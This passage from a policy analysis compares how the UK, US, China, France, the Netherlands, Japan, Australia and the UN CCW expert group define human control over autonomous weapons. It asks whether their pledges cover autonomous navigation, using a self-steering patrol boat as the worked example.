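The ministry's next set of rules, JSP 936, was more relevant to navigation. Issued in November 2024, it is the ministry's main framework for dependable AI. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Implementing dependable AI in Defence* that the framework covers AI across defence, including robotic and autonomous systems. Software that uses AI to steer a boat should therefore come under it, whether or not the boat is armed.

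The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* bases policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. The ministry expects that developers can achieve this control by modifying "a system or capability", either in itself or as part of a wider "system of systems". This wording is not confined to weapons, though officials may well have had weapons in mind. The reference to a wider system matters for the patrol boat because the human control could come from the operator's console ashore, the radio link and the rule for what happens when the link fails, even if nothing on the boat requires a person.

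The ethical principles in the 2022 policy are similarly broad. One of them calls for clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and for defined means of human control throughout their lives. The Ministry of Defence has since made senior officers responsible for checking that each part of the department has processes to apply these principles. For the boat's navigation software, that principle would mean that someone is responsible for it and that someone has worked out in advance how a person can intervene, but a person would not have to approve each turn.

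Singapore's ministry describes the collision-avoidance software on its boats as rules-based. A British boat with similar software might fall outside rules written for AI, but those rules would cover a boat with a learned steering system. The two boats could behave identically around a ferry, so whether the public benefits from these safeguards may depend on how a programmer wrote the software.

### The British wording in 2026

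In the most recent clear statement by a British defence minister, Luke Pollard wrote on 23 April 2026 that his department rules out "autonomous capabilities which operate without context appropriate human involvement" (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces*, 2026). Read literally, this covers navigation, since a minehunter that steers itself is an autonomous capability in ordinary military English. But Pollard was probably thinking of fully autonomous lethal operations, because the MP had asked whether the armed services could legally require AI companies to carry them out.

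Even if he meant to include navigation, the patrol boat would satisfy the pledge. An operator marks its area, watches its progress and can take over, and crossing a strait plausibly requires no more involvement than that. Read literally, Astor's 2013 promise sounds far more demanding than Pollard's, although Pollard's covers at least as many machines.

In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said there must always be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, some officials wanted human involvement in targeting to become optional. Carns insisted that his views fitted existing policy, noting that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The 2022 policy gives his argument some support, because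 it accepts parameters set in advance as a form of human involvement, and a missile fired into a defined area at a defined type of target has such parameters.

Carns had left the post by July, and the United Kingdom had a new prime minister by late August. The new government has not visibly replaced the 2022 wording. On 20 October, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the Foreign Office described its aim as the "safe, legal and ethical" use of military AI. It did not mention human control, but the question was about international cooperation, so the omission probably means little. The wording in force is therefore Pollard's answer, the wider rules of JSP 936, and the 2022 sentence on weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

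The government is also buying more machines that the wording might cover. Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) puts planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030. In September 2026 Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed British undersea vessel, fired a heavyweight torpedo. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) called this the first such launch by the United Kingdom or the United States. Radio barely travels through seawater, so a vessel of this kind has to do much of its own navigation when submerged, and a promise that someone would always be steering it would be very difficult to keep.

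### Five other governments

China has used some of the widest language. In a position paper for the CCW talks in 2018, it described LAWS by five features, including no human control throughout a task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. A task includes getting to the target, so any human control along the way would seem to take a weapon out of the category. The patrol boat is well outside that category. In a second paper in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Acceptable weapons must always be under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time.

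That second condition would affect movement. A boat that selected its own targets would not meet it whenever the radio link dropped, even if the boat was only sailing home, because nobody could suspend the boat. Read literally, this 2022 condition is stricter than anything in the British texts. China's 2018 category is so narrow that it rules out almost nothing.

French ministers have focused on the decision to kill. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in April 2019 that France refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it said France should renounce, from lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. It accepted that commanders could leave even identification and engagement to the second kind, within limits the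 commanders had set. If France accepts this, it has little reason to object to autonomous navigation, such as a boat steering itself around a ferry.

The Dutch position is more useful on where a weapon goes. In 2015 two advisory bodies recommended that the Netherlands insist on meaningful human control, and the government broadly agreed the following year. The advisers defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria after a human has decided to deploy it, and that humans cannot stop once the attack has begun. They placed human control in what they called the wider loop, in which people choose the target and the weapon, assess the likely harm to civilians, and plan the attack in time and space before launch. Human control therefore covered where and when the weapon operates, though the advisers did not ask anyone to steer it.

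Japan has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human involvement, but argues that other autonomous systems can reduce human error and save labour. Its defence ministry's June 2025 guidelines cover research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project by how much the AI's output affects the equipment's destructive power. A missile that identifies its own targets would be high-risk and face legal, policy and technical reviews, in which officials check that humans remain involved and responsible. A boat's steering software would probably be low-risk, unless it also influenced what the boat attacked.

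In 2019 Australia presented a "system of control" to the CCW talks, a series of checks running from law and design through testing, training, planning and use to a review afterwards. Several of these checks could catch a faulty steering system without anyone having to decide whether steering was a critical function. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 is also general. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, it requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and controls in proportion to the risk. The same article criticises the policy for giving little detail on implementation and says the armed forces are still reviewing the doctrine that would turn it into an operational standard.

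| Text | What humans are to control | What counts as control | When | Position of the patrol boat's steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2013 | The operation of weapons or weapons systems | Identifying targets; setting parameters for automatic defences | Before or during use | Covered by the literal words, but not by ministers' explanations |
| United Kingdom, in force in 2026 | Weapons that identify, select and attack; under JSP 936, AI systems generally | Context-appropriate human involvement | Throughout the system's life | Outside the weapons sentence; inside JSP 936 if it uses AI |
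| Australia, 2019 and 2026 | The whole process of developing and using a system | Layered checks in proportion to risk | From design to review after use | Checked as part of the system |
| China, 2018 and 2022 | The execution of the task | Ability to suspend the weapon at any time | During use | Outside, unless the boat selects its own targets |
| France, 2019 and 2021 | The decision of life or death | Limits set by a commander | Mainly before use | Outside |
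| Japan, 2025 | AI equipment, according to its effect on destructive power | Human involvement and clear responsibility | Research and development | Probably low-risk |
| Netherlands, 2015–2016 | The decision to deploy a weapon against chosen targets | Choice of target and weapon; planning in time and space | Before launch | Outside, but the area of an attack is covered |

None of these pledges requires a person to steer. They differ most on when humans must exercise control. China insists on being able to suspend a weapon at any time, while the other governments allow much of that control to be exercised in advance.

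### The case for a narrow reading

On the narrow reading, a human-control pledge covers the use of force but not navigation. The wording of the more recent texts is the best argument for this reading. The British government refers to lethal force and to weapons that identify, select and attack. In an undated answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, the ministry disclaimed systems without human intervention "in the weapon command and control chain". Navigation does not easily fit that description. France's promise also concerns who decides on life and death.

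What governments buy supports the same conclusion. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), published in the same month as the policy on human involvement, promoted autonomous resupply systems and combat vehicles that would keep people out of danger. Officials are unlikely to have praised self-driving vehicles in one document and forbidden them in its companion. Pollard also wrote, in Parallel Parliament's *Uncrewed Systems* (2025), that the Royal Navy was already moving to uncrewed autonomous surface systems, particularly for dealing with mines. The ministry handles the safety of such vessels separately from that policy. The UK Defence Journal reported in September 2026 that the ministry was still working with the Defence Maritime Regulator on how to regulate and classify them.

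There is also a humanitarian argument against the wide reading. An uncrewed minehunter can strike a mine without killing any sailors, and a self-driving supply vehicle spares a driver from ambush. If a pledge to keep humans in charge of killing required them to be aboard, it would lead to deaths without protecting anyone. Supporters of the wide reading could answer that an operator can steer from shore, but this requires a working link, which may not be available underwater or under jamming.

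The 2013 pledge is the hardest text to reconcile with this reading, because Astor said "weapons systems" and said "always" twice. His defenders have to rely on the rest of the debate, which was about firing, and on Burt's explanation, which was about targets. That seems a fair way to read a spoken answer, but it is less satisfying for a sentence that ministers later quoted by itself as a guarantee.

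Conduct is also limited evidence of what a pledge covers, because a government that buys equipment that seems to conflict with its promise may have meant the promise narrowly or may have broken it. The British purchases are stronger evidence of a narrow meaning because the ministry announced the policy and its enthusiasm for autonomous vehicles together, and nobody in government seems to have noticed a conflict.

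### The case for a wide reading

On the wide reading, the promise covers the whole machine, including how it moves. One argument for this is that most people who hear that weapon systems will always be under human control imagine somebody in charge of the whole machine, not just its gun. In *Killer Robots*, the campaign group Article 36 took the British statements as a commitment that "the operation of weapon systems" would remain under human control, and it wanted to build on that. The ministry also has reason to care how the public understands its words, since it acknowledged in the 2022 policy that failing to address concerns about AI risked "losing public consent".

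This argument is stronger as a case for clearer drafting than as evidence of what ministers promised. Griffith opened the June 2013 debate by defining the machines that worried her as those that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and Burt accepted her definition. Article 36 itself noted that the government expected to use more unmanned and automated systems. The people following the subject most closely therefore knew that the dispute was about attacks, even if a casual listener did not.

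A better argument is that controlling force requires some control over where the weapon goes. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times reported that the Latvian military was discussing a theory that the drones, meant for a Russian oil facility, had locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. The cause is unproven, but on either account the drones hit a place that nobody had meant them to attack.

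In *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), Hayir argues that the ICRC's phrase "critical functions" is too vague, and that whether a function is critical should depend on its relevance to IHL. Like Boulanin, she would judge autonomy function by function, so the classification of navigation would vary between systems. It would be critical on a drone that attacks any matching object it finds at the end of its route, and much less so on a patrol boat whose operator looks at each target before firing.

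The official texts partly support this. British ministers have said since 2013 that setting parameters can be the human element in an automatic weapon, and for a loitering munition most of those parameters limit movement. The Dutch advisers explicitly counted planning in time and space as part of human control. A government that relies on parameters for human control cannot also maintain that its pledge does not cover movement.

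But this supports only a weaker version of the wide reading. Humans have to set limits on where such a weapon goes, and the weapon has to be able to keep to them, but humans do not have to steer it within those limits. A loitering munition that finds its own way around a hill inside its permitted area is still doing what its operators allowed. If it drifts out of that area, the operators lose the only control they had over it.

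The narrow reading therefore fits the patrol boat, and it fits the British wording of 2022 better than any other reading. It fits badly once the weapon chooses what to attack. Deleting the boat's patrol boundary might be reckless and could send an armed vessel into a neighbour's waters, but an operator would still decide on every shot and the British pledge on weapons would still hold. If the navy deleted the boundary from a loitering munition that selects its own targets, it would be hard to say what human involvement remained beyond the decision to launch.

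## United States rules for weapons and for other military AI

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, is an internal order that Defense Department officials use to decide which weapons need special approval. It contains no commitment to human control, and it does not cover unarmed craft, however autonomous they are. Broader rules cover all of the department's AI, including software that only steers, but they are much less demanding.

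### How officials sort a weapon

The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart, but imposed no major new limits. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

Under the revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), officials in effect work through these steps:

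1. Is the system armed? If not, the directive does not apply.
2. Once someone has activated it, can it select and engage targets without an operator? If not, it has to meet the directive's standards for design and testing but needs no special approval.
3. If it can, does an exemption apply? The main exemptions are for defensive weapons that an operator supervises.
4. If no exemption applies, have senior officials approved the weapon? They have to do so before formal development and again before it enters service.
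5. If the need is too urgent for that, has the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review?

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to "a human operator". The 2023 definition refers to "further intervention by an operator". Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

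A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". As long as the operator chooses the targets, the software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition on its final approach.

Under US rules, terminal guidance of the kind used in Ukraine is a weapon function, but it does not make a weapon autonomous. A drone would be autonomous if it were designed to attack a similar truck after losing the one its pilot chose, because no operator would have selected the second truck. An operator can also select a specific target group, but that has to be something like a particular formation of tanks, not a type of tank.

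### Unarmed craft, and what happens when they gain a weapon

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance and any other system that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, said that several other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

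According to a GlobalSpec catalogue entry, the 2012 list of exclusions included "unarmed, unmanned platforms". The revised exclusion covers all unarmed platforms, crewed or uncrewed. The directive therefore does not apply to an unarmed boat that plans its own voyage, avoids traffic and decides when to turn back.

Once someone fits a gun to the boat, the directive covers the whole boat, including its steering, because the department's dictionary of military terms treats a weapon's means of delivery as part of the weapon system. The department then has to test the boat's hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and poor communications, all of which can disrupt navigation. Operators must also get clear information about what the system is doing and clear procedures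 for switching its functions on and off.

However, whether arming a boat requires senior approval depends on what the gun can do, as five versions of the patrol boat show.

| Version of the boat | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Steers itself and carries no weapon | Outside the directive | Not needed |
| Fires only when the operator gives the order | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Tracks a vessel the operator has chosen and picks the moment to fire | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
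| Shoots at incoming drones by itself to protect the boat, while an operator can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not needed, because an exemption applies |
| Searches the strait for hostile boats and attacks them by itself | Autonomous | Needed twice |

The steering software could be identical in all five versions.

The exemption for crewless craft that defend themselves is broader than the one for bases and crewed ships. Automatic defences on bases and crewed ships are exempt only when they are there to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. The directive sets no such condition for defending crewless vehicles and vessels. In both cases an operator must be able to intervene, and the targets must be materiel, which means equipment and not people. It is unclear whether a speedboat with three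 people aboard counts as materiel, and the directive's glossary relies on another dictionary to define the term.

A weapon is exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous if the department does not intend it to function as an autonomous weapon in any mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy. On those weapons, a rule keeps a human in charge of choosing targets, but nothing in the machine prevents someone from breaking it. Commanders need approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

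### How navigation can affect the category

Some homing munitions fly towards the target's expected location before switching on the seeker, the sensor that finds the target. Under the directive, these munitions count as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets an operator selected. That chance depends on how accurately the munition navigates.

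Suppose an operator selects a ship, the nearest other ship is 3 km away, and the seeker can detect ships within 2 km in every direction. If the munition arrives within 1 km of the right place, the other ship is out of range of the seeker. If it arrives 1.5 km off, toward the other ship, the seeker detects both. The seeker then has to select one, although the operator has done nothing differently and the weapon is still formally semi-autonomous.

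The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match what commanders and operators intended. If a weapon cannot do that, it must stop the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon that cannot determine its location cannot reliably follow this rule, so the rule in effect requires accurate navigation. But the rule covers engagements, and it does not apply in the same way to the many hours a patrol boat spends moving without firing.

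### Senior review and the waiver

Unless it qualifies for an exemption, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials have to verify that commanders and operators can exercise judgment over the use of force, that the weapon will stay within its intended time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Early experiments do not need this approval, because formal development starts only after a programme has a fairly mature design.

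An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to take it outside the original approval. New navigation software could require such a review, for example if it let a munition designed for open desert search a city.

Any of the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver would leave the separate rule on human judgment in force but remove the step at which senior officials check that the weapon complies.

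It is unclear how often the department has used this procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a defence official declined to discuss individual weapons. The department may have built few weapons that needed the review, or may have kept the reviews secret.

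### Judgment is different from control

The directive's central rule is that designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule differs from a promise of human control in several ways.

Control suggests that someone can influence a weapon while it is operating, whereas judgment can end at launch. A commander might study an area, conclude that the only vehicles in it are enemy tanks, and release a munition to find and attack them. That commander has exercised judgment even if nobody can call the munition back. The directive allows for weapons like this and does not ban any category of autonomous weapon.

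The word "appropriate" is also flexible. Human Rights Watch complained that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon system. On that view, steering a boat between waypoints could require almost no human judgment. In any case, the rule is about judgment over the use of force, and a boat that is only steering around a ferry is not using force.

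The American wording still has some merit. An operator who has two seconds to approve each shot from a blurred picture has control in a narrow sense but can hardly exercise judgment. The directive requires both training in what the system can and cannot do and an interface that lets operators make informed decisions about targets, while a government could keep a promise of human control without providing either.

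American officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. The directive does not contain that phrase. It also exempts from senior review some weapons that fire by themselves unless an operator stops them, which people in this field usually call having a human "on the loop". If the official's statement is a pledge, it goes further than the directive.

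### Rules that reach software which only steers

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Unlike the directive, the principles also apply to AI unrelated to weapons.

The last two, reliability and governability, matter most for navigation. Reliable AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it within those uses throughout its life. A navy that had tested a boat's steering software only in open water would have to test it further before sending the boat into a busy strait. Governable AI must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

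For the patrol boat, governability requires at least a way to switch off the autopilot, but nobody has to watch the boat all night. If the boat crossed its boundary while the radio link was down, an onboard monitor could stop the engine. This would arguably be enough, since the principle doesn't specify whether a person must disengage the system. But a boat that stops in a shipping lane is a hazard, so its designers would also have to work out a safe fallback, such as anchoring or heading slowly for shallow water.

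The principles probably cover simple software as well as learned systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, the department treats AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence. This includes "the smart software behind autonomous physical systems". Collision-avoidance software that follows fixed rules, like that on Singapore's boats, could fit this description, although it might fall outside the British rules for AI.

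The principles are broad, but the department does not enforce them very strictly. A 2021 memo turned them into six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the 2021 memo was "not a department instruction". Her team surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

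Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by then, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that a project can get under way without meeting the tenets, which would be much harder if the tenets were binding.

A presidential order from June 2026 is more forceful. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), national security agencies "shall assure" that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerable" refers to shaping a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, not to steering a vehicle. "Controllability" is more relevant to navigation, because the order defines it as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". This is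 probably the closest that American policy comes to requiring control over autonomous navigation. The order does not specify how quickly the correction has to come or whether a person has to make it, and outsiders cannot enforce it in court.

The United States has also promoted similar standards abroad. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By the end of 2024, more than fifty states supported it. The declaration covers military AI from weapons to payroll software, and expressly includes AI that enables autonomous functions. Endorsing states agreed that they should give military AI well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, and have safeguards to limit the damage when it fails, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

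The declaration clearly covers autonomous navigation, but it is not legally binding and lists what states "should" do. It calls for oversight by senior officials only for uses with serious consequences, which might include steering a large armed ship but probably not a small unarmed survey boat. A state that endorsed the declaration and then bought a boat whose autopilot could not be switched off would have ignored a standard it publicly supported, but it would not have broken any treaty.

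### Did the department drop the human-judgment rule in 2026?

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo on AI strategy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

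The public text of the memo does not support this, because it does not mention Directive 3000.09, human judgment or any change to the approval of autonomous weapons (Department of War, 2026). Later events also suggest the requirement survived. In June the president ordered an update of the directive, which would make little sense if it had already lost its central rule, and a defence official was still citing the directive to NOTUS that month.

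Human Rights Watch still had reason to worry. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, and he created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is not a statute, so the board could in principle waive parts of it without going through the deputy secretary, though there is no public evidence that it has. The memo also has a classified annex, which could contain further provisions.

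The June order gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The 2023 version is the latest publicly known.

Senator Ruben Gallego was worried about the speed of the change and asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up the use of new weapons, shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but also thought Congress should write the human role into law.

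Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment and responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does not define those levels. Enacting the bill would still make a difference, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. However, the bill's wording is about planning attacks, so it would do little to regulate navigation.

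The department is preparing to use far more crewless craft. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single command, with a target of initial operations by October 2027. If Congress authorises it as a combatant command, its head will have the same duties under the directive as other combatant commanders, including ensuring that nobody modifies a weapon to operate outside its exemption without approval.

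### The dispute with Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also tried to set a limit by refusing to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of American citizens. The department rejected these conditions on 27 February 2026. Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and soon signed a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products. Human Rights Watch describes Anthropic's limit as applying to weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. That is stricter than the directive, which allows such weapons if senior officials approve them, but it would not by itself stop a model from planning a boat's route. The June order then told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What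 Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this largely a response to the dispute.

The same order requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. For example, a company whose software steered a navy's boats could not keep a remote off switch to stop uses it disliked. The limits on such software would therefore have to come from the law and the government's own policies. Because the directive is policy rather than law, a contract that allows "any lawful use" might not prevent a use that only the directive forbids.

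### The Air Force's crewless wingman

The Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crewless jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in 2025. Anduril said nobody flew its aircraft with a stick and throttle, even on the first flight. The software followed a mission plan, handled the flight controls and throttle, and brought the aircraft back to land when an operator pressed a button. Air Force officials have said a human will decide whether to use weapons.

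Anduril called that flight "semi-autonomous", meaning that software flew the aircraft while a person supervised. In the directive, the same word describes who selects the targets. An armed wingman could take off, keep formation, dodge a missile and land on its own, and it would still be a semi-autonomous weapon system as long as it attacked only targets an operator had selected. It would need thorough testing but no senior review.

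The Air Force would need both approvals to add a mode in which the wingman chose on its own which enemy aircraft to attack. A defensive mode could still be exempt. For example, a wingman that shot down missiles aimed at other crewless aircraft would not need senior review, as long as an operator could intervene.

Keeping the decision with a human may also give that person less control than it seems to. Suppose a fighter pilot sees four enemy aircraft on a display and orders the wingman to attack them. The directive's glossary gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a group that an operator can select as a whole. If jamming then cut the link, the wingman could still decide how to approach, which aircraft to attack first and when to fire, and it would still count as semi-autonomous. A human would have decided to use force, but would have made only one decision about all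 four aircraft and had no say in what the wingman did afterwards.

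## The United Nations text on autonomous weapons and what it says about navigation

The closest thing to an agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon is in the final report of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, meaning that no participating government blocked it. A weapon does not meet the report's definition merely because it steers itself. But the group also agreed on ways to keep autonomous weapons under control, and some of these affect where a weapon may go and how long it may stay there.

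In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and from June, July and September 2026.

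Much of what is known about the last week of debate comes from the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which are not official records and contain mistakes. LAWS often appears as "laws", and where a delegate from Singapore seems to talk about setting "mission perimeters", the word was probably "parameters".

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

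The definition is in paragraph 25. The Chair called it a "working characterization" because several delegations did not want it to look like a final legal definition. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the adopted wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The table applies that wording to the patrol boat.

| Wording | What it requires | The patrol boat |
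|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | At least one weapon, plus equipment that works with it | Yes: a gun, cameras and a computer |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | The ability to do all three | Only if its software could do this with the gun |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | The ability to kill | Yes: the gun can kill |
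| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | The ability to do it with no operator taking part | No: the gun fires only on an operator's order |

Navigation alone does not meet this description. To avoid a ferry, the boat has to detect it and may have to identify it, but it does not select the ferry as a target or use force against it. An unarmed survey boat also lacks the weapon that the description requires.

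To meet paragraph 25, the boat must be able to identify, select and engage a target. In November 2024 the provisional wording was still "identify and/or select" (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a weapon could have qualified by doing only one of those before it engaged. The change matters for craft like BAE Systems' demonstration boat, which identified and pursued a simulated threat by itself in one run and fired with human authorisation in another. Whether it meets paragraph 25 depends on whether its software could do all three in a single attack without anyone authorising the shot.

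That question is about what the boat could do, even if its owner never intends to use it that way. India had wanted the definition to cover only systems "designed to" carry out these functions. Shortly before the report was adopted, the Chair said for the record that the group had not accepted such proposals, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters, according to a United Nations transcript. Under the American directive, by contrast, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous because the department does not intend to use its autonomous mode. If the patrol boat's gun had such a mode, the boat would meet paragraph 25 even if the navy had forbidden the mode's use.

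The reference to loss of life was a late addition. On 31 August the Chair proposed the words "with lethal force", which South Korea and Australia had asked for. Panama objected that a civilian might lose a limb and survive, and that the law protects civilians from injury as well as death. Paragraph 25(b) deals with this objection by keeping a system that can kill within the definition even when someone uses it in a way that kills nobody.

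A navigation failure can also kill someone without being an attack. If the patrol boat's autopilot ran down a swimmer without any operator intervening, the boat would not have engaged a target. A boat packed with explosives, however, attacks by steering into something. If it looks for ships by itself and rams one, the navigation software carries out the engagement, and paragraph 25 covers the boat.

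The last phrase in the table also matters in the opposite case, where a person steers by remote control and the gun chooses its own targets. The December 2025 draft referred to a lack of human intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. The final text omits that phrase, so a government could try to argue that the person steering is "operating the system" and that the weapon is therefore not autonomous. This argument would be weak, because the gun could still do all three tasks without that person's help.

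### Targets that a human has partly chosen

Paragraph 25(a) separates weapons that choose their own targets from weapons that only pursue targets a human has chosen. A weapon still meets the definition if someone gives it only a set of possible targets or a description of them, such as any tank in a certain valley. It does not meet the definition if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined a specific target or a specific group of targets.

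Norway gave examples of how it understood this. An enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, even if the operator knows who each of them is. The Chair's recorded understanding is similar but less detailed. A group counts as specific if the personnel have determined it themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation, but not if the system decides which members of a category to attack.

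A drone with terminal guidance is therefore outside the definition if it can only attack the truck that its pilot locked on to. If it can lose that truck and switch to a similar-looking one, it is probably within the definition, because no human chose the second truck. The American directive leads to much the same result.

Several governments thought this exclusion too broad for weapons that travel for a long time. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the system operates "in space and time". Suppose an operator selects a ship that can move at 30 km/h. A munition that arrives after 10 minutes has to search within 5 km of the ship's last known position, an area of about 79 square km. If the munition takes three hours, the ship could be up to 90 km away, and the search area is about 25,400 square km. The operator has chosen the same ship in both cases,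 but the slower munition has to search a much larger area and tell that ship from any others it meets.

To address this, the Chair proposed that the personnel also have to determine the moment of engagement. China replied that weapons that wait for a target had existed since the First World War and their users could never know the moment in advance. The United Kingdom suggested the word "circumstances" instead, and the United States suggested "timing". Singapore pointed out that an operator can plan for the weather or an enemy's reaction but cannot determine either. When the Chair recorded the group's understanding on 4 September, he explained who has to choose a specific group but did not mention how long before an engagement they may choose it.

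### Whether a steering component can still count

Paragraph 25 does not cover a boat that can steer itself but cannot choose its own targets. It is less clear whether the boat's navigation equipment could become part of another system that the paragraph does cover.

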